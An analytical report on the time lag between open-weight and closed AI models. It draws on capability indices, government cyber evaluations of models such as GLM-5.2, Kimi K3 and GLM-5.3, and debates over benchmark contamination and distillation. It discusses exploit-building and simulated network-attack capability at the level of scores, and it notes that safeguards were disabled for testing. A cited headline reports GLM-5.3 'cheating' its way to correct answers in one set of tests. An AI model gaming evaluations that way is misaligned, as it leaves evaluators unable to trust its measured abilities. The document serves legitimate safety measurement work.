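Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Its later linear fit, which starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, gives 14 points a year. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 or 15 points a year is nearly three doublings, or one about every four months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for roughly the same period. The two results are not independent because they cover many of the same models, but a disagreement would have been worrying.

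### The published lag estimates

Epoch AI's first estimate, made in 2024 before it had the ECI, put open models about a year behind closed ones. It later calculated a similar lag for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match it, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Two months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, on the ECI. There was then no measurable gap for a few weeks, until the release of o1-mini.

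In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3 months. The underlying calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a score gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Both intervals are wide, and because the second starts at zero, the data barely establish a score gap.

In December 2025, AISI's *Trends Report* put the lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, a range it took from external data. This range and Epoch's average of three months can both be right. Epoch's average covers almost three years, including the summer of 2024, when the gap vanished, and the leading open-weight models in late 2025 were further behind than that average.

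In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by 4 months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11 points) since January, which it called slightly larger than its October result. Epoch had also changed its averaging method. In October it measured how long open-weight models had taken to match each score in the range they had reached, and averaged across those scores. In May it averaged over days, which also counts the wait between open-weight releases and usually gives a higher number from the same data. This change alone may explain the rise from 3 to 4 months, and 4 lies within October's interval anyway.

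Raschka's figures of 3 December 2026 show a lag at release of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. These are figures for single models rather than an average. He puts the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart on that date.

### Eight points or four months?

Epoch's two figures for May 2026, an 8-point gap and a four-month lag, don't seem to be consistent. The frontier would take 6.4 months to rise 8 points at a rate of 15 points a year, or 6.9 months at 14 points a year.

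Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random, with some results repeated and others left out, and refits the index each time. It uses a generous standard: an open-weight model counts as having matched an earlier closed leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag was six months.

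The headline lag gives open-weight models the benefit of the doubt, but the headline score gap of 8 points doesn't. That gap is the difference between the average scores from January to late May, which were about 157 for the best closed model and about 149 for the best open-weight model.

Kimi K2.5's lag depends heavily on whether its score counts as a match for GPT-5's. K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with an ECI of 148.2. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, so by the plain scores K2.5 was 173 days behind. But the 1.8-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since K2.5's interval ran from 145 to 155. If K2.5 counts as having matched GPT-5, the lag runs from the next clear record, which Gemini 3 Pro set on 18 November with 153.5, and falls to 70 days. The difference is this large because the closed frontier hardly moved in the 103 days between those two releases.

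If the frontier rose in a straight line, the lag would always equal the score gap divided by the speed. It rises in steps, some of them long, so the average lag only roughly matches the average gap divided by the speed. These steps, together with rounding, are enough to explain the difference between the six months from the strict rule and the 6.4 to 6.9 months from the division. October's figures had the same mismatch. A gap of 7 points at 15 points a year gives 5.6 months, but Epoch reported 3.5.

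As a side effect, the 5% rule favours poorly tested models. Few or inconsistent benchmark results make a model's score more uncertain and so harder to distinguish from that of a newer, better closed model, which shortens the measured lag. The rule makes sense for a cautious defender, who might ask when we can no longer rule out that open-weight models have reached a given level. But six months is the better estimate of how far behind they are, and it also fits the time horizons better. At 5 points per doubling, 8 points is a factor of three in task length. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2.8, whereas a four-month lag gives only 2.

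### Is the gap closing?

The published estimates of the lag are, in order, a year, 3 months, 4 to 8 months, 4 months and 64 days. They are not comparable enough to show that the gap is closing fast, because they come from at least three different methods and two indices, and one of them is for a single model. For a fairer comparison, the next table takes all its scores from the later edition by Epoch AI and measures every lag as Raschka does, from the first closed model with at least the same score. It covers nine open-weight models that each set a new open-weight record.

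| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag at release | Score gap that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 162 days | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 100 days | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 days | 6.6 |
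| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days | 5.2 |

(Epoch dates Kimi K3 to 16 July. If Moonshot put the weights online only at the end of the month, the lag is 148 days.)

The lag grew during 2025, from about a month to more than seven, and has since fluctuated between four and seven months with no steady decline. The late-2025 values, 204 and 229 days, fall within the *Trends Report*'s range of four to eight months. The score gap was also larger in July 2026 than in January 2025. Single rows are not very reliable because some of the scores are so close. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, and if it had fallen just short, its lag would have been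 116 days instead of 100. But it would take many errors in the same direction for the true trend to be downward.

On the Artificial Analysis indices, the lag of open-weight models rose and then fell. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to 324 open-weight models and kept the 23 that had set a record. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Raschka's lags on the Progress Index rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, his earliest figure, to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

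The peak of 9.8 months is doubtful. Version 4.1 of the index consists of tests that are hard for 2026 models, so older models cluster near the bottom, where small differences decide the order. yaroslavvb warns about this for 2023 models and manually removed one from the list because the index had ranked it above clearly stronger models. The index puts DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, but on the ECI DeepSeek-V3 scores well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a lag of 105 days.

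The indices also give different lags for newer models. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, where it matched GPT-5.4. On the ECI, it scores more than 4 points below GPT-5.4 and its lag is nearly seven months. DeepSeek-R1's lag is shorter on the ECI, at 34 days compared with 130 on the Progress Index. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1's release. R1 scores above both on the ECI, so its first closed match there is o1, which came out that December. The choice of index can therefore change a model's lag by three months or more, which is as large as most of the trends people claim to see.

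The gap between open and proprietary models was closing from 2023 to the summer of 2024, when the lag fell from 14 months at the level of GPT-4 to almost nothing. ECI figures from January 2025 to July 2026 don't show the gap closing, although Epoch AI introduces its own research on the subject by saying that open models "are getting closer" to the best proprietary ones. The Progress Index does show it closing from January 2025 to November 2026, but that result depends on three releases, two of them from Moonshot. The evidence that the gap is currently closing depends heavily on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after the period covered by the ECI figures here.

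## Government tests of open and closed models side by side

A general index combines coding, mathematics, science and office work into one number. Officials worried about misuse want to know about particular abilities, above all how well a model can break into computer systems, and how far the model lags on a general index may be a poor guide to that. CAISI and AISI have therefore run the same cyber tests on open-weight and closed models themselves, which also avoids relying on developers' scores.

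CAISI began the series in September 2025 with a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), results from the older cyber tests Cybench and CVE-Bench still count towards CAISI's capability scale.

### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment three weeks later and judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its cyber capability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months.

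CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, because a company's hosted version may behave differently from the downloadable one. It used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which is apparently what Z.ai serves to its own customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It could reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models only through cloud services.

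The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
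| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Top models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos Preview there is weak evidence that it is better at mathematics. The top scores on the two cyber tests are much further from the maximum, and GLM-5.2 came last on both.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The score is the share of milestones a model reaches, out of 16 that range from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% means that it reached about a fifth of the milestones, not that it built complete attacks for a fifth of the flaws. CTF-Archive gives no partial credit and counts how many puzzles from a university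 training platform a model solves.

### AISI's narrow tasks and simulated network

In mid-July, AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the best open-weight cyber model at the time of their release.

The first part has 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or analysing software without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI used only these 70 of the 96 tasks in its full suite so that it could compare the results with older ones.

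The second part is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had already used to test Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI recorded how many steps the model completed.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Closest closed model on The Last Ones |
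|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. That fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that AISI did not count as part of the cyber frontier, so its lag on that test must be longer than seven months.

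The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is the best-supported result. AISI found it at all four difficulty levels, and CAISI reached the same conclusion with different tasks. V4-Pro's match is less exact. Import AI (2026) interprets AISI's chart as placing the model between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. Because V4-Pro beat GPT-5, Opus 4.5 is the right model from which to measure its lag.

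AISI contrasts the lag of four to seven months with the six to ten months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It cites the older range when discussing the narrow tasks, where the lag has clearly shrunk, to four and five months. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is still within the old range. AISI hasn't published the individual results behind that range, so outsiders can't check how similar the two sets of models and tests were.

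### Why a long attack gives a longer lag

Small differences in reliability grow over a long sequence of steps. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. Over 32 steps, the first model completes the attack in 52% of its attempts (0.98³²) and the second in 19% (0.95³²).

This explains why the score gap is larger on a long test, but not why the lag is longer, because the closed models had to get through the same 32 steps. If GLM-5.2 had been as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would have matched Opus 4.6 on the whole attack. It must have lacked something that the narrow tasks measure poorly or not at all.

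In AISI's records of the attempts, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the particular security skill needed for the next step. Because the steps are sequential, one missing skill can stop a model that could have done some of the later steps. Alternatively, it may have been worse at following a plan over a long stretch of work. AISI can't tell from these records which of the two happened.

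The difference between four and seven months is also less precise than it looks, because the leading closed models come out at intervals. If an open-weight model does slightly worse, its closest match may change from a model released in February to one released the previous November, which adds almost three months to the measured gap. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges, compared with 70 narrow tasks.

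Still, figures from Z.ai for its next model, GLM-5.3, show a similar pattern. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws. GLM-5.3 was well behind at building working attacks. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, compared with 181 and 247 for Mythos 5, so the gap widened with more time. Nobody had independently verified these figures, although a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own model.

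### The same number of tokens, but not the same cost

AISI gave the models equal token limits, but tokens from the open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

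At that last ratio, someone could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. If V4-Pro has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A test that allows each model the same spending could therefore show a shorter lag than one that allows each the same number of tokens. Extra attempts help much less when a model gets stuck at the same point every time, as may have happened on the simulated network.

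These cost figures are rough because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and used the developers' list prices only for the comparison. The cost per task also covers only tasks that were easy for both models. AISI checked whether a larger budget changed its conclusions on narrow tasks. With all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model was still matched with the same closed model, but both sides got the larger budget in that check.

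### Why the institutes switched off closed models' safeguards

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards. Otherwise a classifier might have blocked some requests, and the model would have scored zero on tasks it could do.

CAISI left the model-level safeguards on in every model, open or closed. It didn't test copies of open-weight models that had been altered to remove refusals. The safeguards probably had very little effect on GLM-5.2's results, since it didn't refuse any of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's requests, mainly on one type of narrow task, and AISI dealt with these refusals by trying again.

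These studies therefore measure the lag in what models can do, which can be quite different from the lag in what the public can do with them. In July 2026, anybody with enough hardware could run GLM-5.2 at the level CAISI measured. Safeguards on the public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could keep ordinary customers from getting the measured performance on the same tasks, and Anthropic allowed only selected organisations to use Mythos Preview. For some attacks, the strongest model available to a person without special access could be an open-weight one, even though it was months behind.

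Unfiltered scores are still the right ones for AISI's purpose, which is to estimate a preparation window. Defenders with early access to a closed model want to know when others will have the same capability without safeguards, so they need to know what the closed model can do with its safeguards off.

### Kimi K3, before its weights came out

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the American and British institutes tested the model together and published preliminary results on 23 July, while the weights were still private (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

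The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control, the top of the scale, with any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with 20 on average.

On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers had built in.

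Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. GPT-5.5, a closed model from three months earlier, completed the same range in three of ten attempts, which is well inside that interval. This result therefore can't show whether Kimi K3 was clearly worse than GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps and its failure to gain full control with any flaw on ExploitBench are better evidence that it was behind the leading models.

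The joint assessment doesn't convert any of this into months. CAISI did place Kimi K3 on its cyber capability scale, but it used only ExploitBench, and the confidence interval is wider than for the other models.

Comparing score gaps does not reveal a trend either. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the leading American models. Two weeks earlier, in CAISI's own report, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 is the better of the two open-weight models, but its gap is larger because the joint test compared it with newer and stronger closed models.

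The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude outputs would contain few good answers to them. This is the outlet's conjecture, and the test results don't show how Moonshot trained the model. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall, so weak cyber skills are not a general feature of Chinese open-weight models.

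### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on 8 July, and the joint assessment scored it at 24.4% on 23 July. The weights hadn't changed, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference.

Chance could explain the difference, but a change in the test conditions is more likely. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second is equally precise, two runs of the same test would differ by three points or more only about one time in fifty. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in its own software, allowed each model 300 messages per flaw and turned on an optional setting called AutoNudge. Changes to any of these, or to how the testers host the model, can alter the score.

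Developers' figures can differ even more from the government's. The site devtake lists Anthropic's ExploitBench scores for three Anthropic models, and Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3. The table shows these next to the institutes' scores.

| Model | CAISI, 8 July | UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 | |
| Kimi K3 | | 32.2 | |
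| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | | | 54.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | | 69 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | | 78 |

Anthropic's and CAISI's scores for Opus 4.8 are nearly the same, but their scores for Mythos Preview differ by 12 points. No single correction can convert one column into the other, so only scores within the same column can be safely compared. Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, appears almost level with Mythos Preview when compared with CAISI's figure, but about 15 points behind when compared with Anthropic's.

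The same caution applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 74.7% on ExploitBench, which is more than double Kimi K3's 32.2% in the joint test. Some of this apparent gain in less than four months may be real, but an unknown part of it comes from the different test conditions.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump in April

In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models only up to the February level. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the next candidate, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks.

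In a government assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, which measured GLM-5.3 as more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

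Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, ran GLM-5.3 and its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of 100 sampled tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none.

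Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and had defended restricting Mythos Preview partly by predicting that such models would spread. But it ran both models on the same test, and the Japanese finding also suggests a large improvement. By the end of August, an open-weight model seems to have become as good at building exploits as the best closed models were in April, less than five months earlier.

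The estimated lag is longer on cyber tasks more broadly. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, reported on 16 October, comes from a separate cyber version of its capability index, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two results may be closer than they look, because Mythos Preview was less than five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out but about six months old when Epoch published. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 and 93 days differ for the same reason.

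An earlier estimate falls between the two. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The time horizon, or the length of task a model can handle, had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so by these figures an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. The horizon depended heavily on how many tokens a model could use, though, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

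GLM-5.3 still seems to be far behind leading closed models on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated scenarios that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. Leading closed models have completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, but these were separate evaluations, so the results aren't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's.

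### Biology

All these lags are for cyber capabilities. AISI says explicitly that its study doesn't support conclusions about anything else.

The biology section of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether its answers are correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions would look more dangerous on this test than one that could answer correctly but refuses, so the scores can't show how far an open-weight model trails closed models in biology knowledge.

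The science tests in the same report are only a rough substitute. FrontierScience includes biology alongside physics and chemistry, and GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on it, 5 points below Opus 4.8 and 8.5 below Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the first difference could easily be chance and the second is borderline. The questions come from science olympiads and have short answers, whereas AISI's own biology work covers tasks such as writing a protocol that works in a laboratory. A small gap on olympiad questions doesn't measure how many months an open-weight model would take to match the best closed one on those tasks.

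## How far the measured lag can be trusted

The measured lags, from about two months to more than seven, depend on which tests the analysts chose, how they ran the models and which models the companies had released. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview 1.5 percentage points apart on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 38 points apart on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Some errors make the lag look shorter than the real difference in ability, and others make it look longer.

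### Saturated tests

Part of that contrast arises because percentages understate differences in ability near the top of a test. The last column below converts each gap to CAISI's capability scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 | 36 |
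| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 | 89 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 | 180 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 | 188 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 | 276 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 | 300 |

The conversion to odds is rough, because the formula assumes every task is either passed or failed and some of these tests give partial credit. But it mostly corrects for the way gaps shrink as scores near the maximum. The gap on PortBench is about 26 times the gap on GPQA Diamond in percentage points, and about eight times on the odds scale.

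Converting the scores from a saturated test can't reveal differences between models that the test didn't measure. All five models that CAISI compared on GPQA Diamond scored between 90.4% and 95.5%, and each score has a standard error of about two points. The data are consistent with anything from GLM-5.2 leading Mythos Preview by almost four points to trailing it by almost seven.

Benchmark saturation can shift the measured lag by months. Once closed models are close to the maximum score, half a year of further progress may add only a point or two, so chance variation can determine which of them an open-weight model matches. If statistical ties count as matches, as they do in Epoch AI's analysis, this uncertainty shortens the lag. Any later progress by open-weight models also narrows the gap, because the closed models' scores can barely rise. Epoch AI limits the problem by requiring at least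 four mid-range scores per model.

### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination means that test questions or their answers got into a model's training data. It is a separate problem from saturation, because a test can saturate without being contaminated and contamination can affect scores at any level. Harder questions fix saturation, but avoiding contamination requires questions that developers haven't seen.

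A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a public test, without copying any of its questions, and then release the version that scores best. The model gets better at that kind of task, but the improvement may not carry over to other work.

Keeping PortBench private makes both harder. A model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks the new program passes. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI, which describes PortBench as uncontaminated, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on the benchmark than the older Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That implies a lag of at least four months in this kind of programming.

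Contamination may not explain the whole difference between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, because models repair well-known projects such as Django and matplotlib in the first and write a new version of a whole program in the second. The gap on ExploitBench is also nearly as large as on PortBench, even though ExploitBench's questions are public. Z.ai may have made little effort to train for such tests, since it published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. Alternatively, open-weight models may be further behind on long technical tasks, whether or not the tests are secret.

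### Public and private tests over time

WeirdML, a private benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, already showed a much longer lag than the general indices in 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but scored below it on these tasks. An updated R1 also fell short, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it.

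That summer, Qwen3-235B-Thinking lagged by just 100 days on Epoch AI's index. The eleven-month lag on WeirdML was a minimum, since the gap was still open. WeirdML is only one benchmark, though, and the post calls its conclusions tentative.

The people who run WeirdML later extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, mostly using scores that Epoch AI had collected. They divided each benchmark into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the lag separately for each level. If o1-preview reached a level first and DeepSeek-R1 then matched it, they recorded a lag of 4.3 months, dated to January 2025, when R1 came out. About 110 such measurements passed their checks.

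By 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, so the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap was smallest on both sets around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, which makes the common trend more believable, although many of the same models appear in both.

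The factor of two is less certain. The public benchmarks are mostly exam-style questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, while the private ones tend to test unfamiliar puzzles, research mathematics and long tasks. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which had the longest lag, are private. Open-weight models may therefore do worse on private tests partly because of what those tests cover.

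Several other problems probably make the private lag too long:

- OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Testers also have to send their questions to a closed model's servers, so some of the private ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through the companies' own systems. If closed models benefited, they crossed the thresholds too early.
- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that got a slightly lucky score. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to get lucky.
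- Testers sometimes skip an important model altogether. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to throw out for that reason, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to let a measurement in. This error could go either way.

The public scores are also weaker because many of them come from the models' own developers, including about 70% of the results on GSM8K, an old test of school arithmetic, and most of those on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

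Eight to ten months is therefore probably too high for the effect of secrecy alone, but some of the difference is likely to be real. The analysts suspect, though they call this speculation, that the gap is wider still in everyday work, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into benchmarks, including private ones. Epoch AI's estimates of four months, or six by its stricter rule, fall in the range for public benchmarks, so they are more likely to understate than overstate the lag on unfamiliar work.

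The difference between a five-month lag and a nine-month lag is large when converted into task length. If task length doubles every four months, the shorter lag corresponds to a factor of 2.4 and the longer one to a factor of 4.8.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

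Distillation can raise test scores more than practical ability because the student learns mainly from prompts its developer chose. Prompts that resemble benchmark questions are easy to write, and their answers are easy to check. On long real-world tasks, the student makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made and ends up in situations that none of the collected answers cover. The size of this effect in the leading open-weight models remains unclear.

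Distillation also makes the lag depend on access to closed models, because a company has to query a model to copy its answers. If closed developers get better at blocking distillation, or keep their strongest models for a few vetted customers, the lag could grow even if open-weight developers remain just as skilled. Anyone who projects the present lag into the future assumes that this access will continue.

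On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, described a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

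In July, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, more specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that he also alleged Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around export controls. Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote, four days before the weights were due for release.

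China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the ministry's statement.

Even people who believe the accusation doubt that distillation explains most of K3's strength. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi writes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but accounts for nowhere near all of it. He attributes many of K3's gains to its size, as it was the largest open-weight model so far. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was also exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

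The release dates support his doubt. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and K3 opened to users on 16 July, 37 days later. That is enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build a model of K3's size around them. The trend line is weaker evidence, because if Chinese developers had been distilling American models for some time, as Anthropic alleged in February, the trend would already include the benefit.

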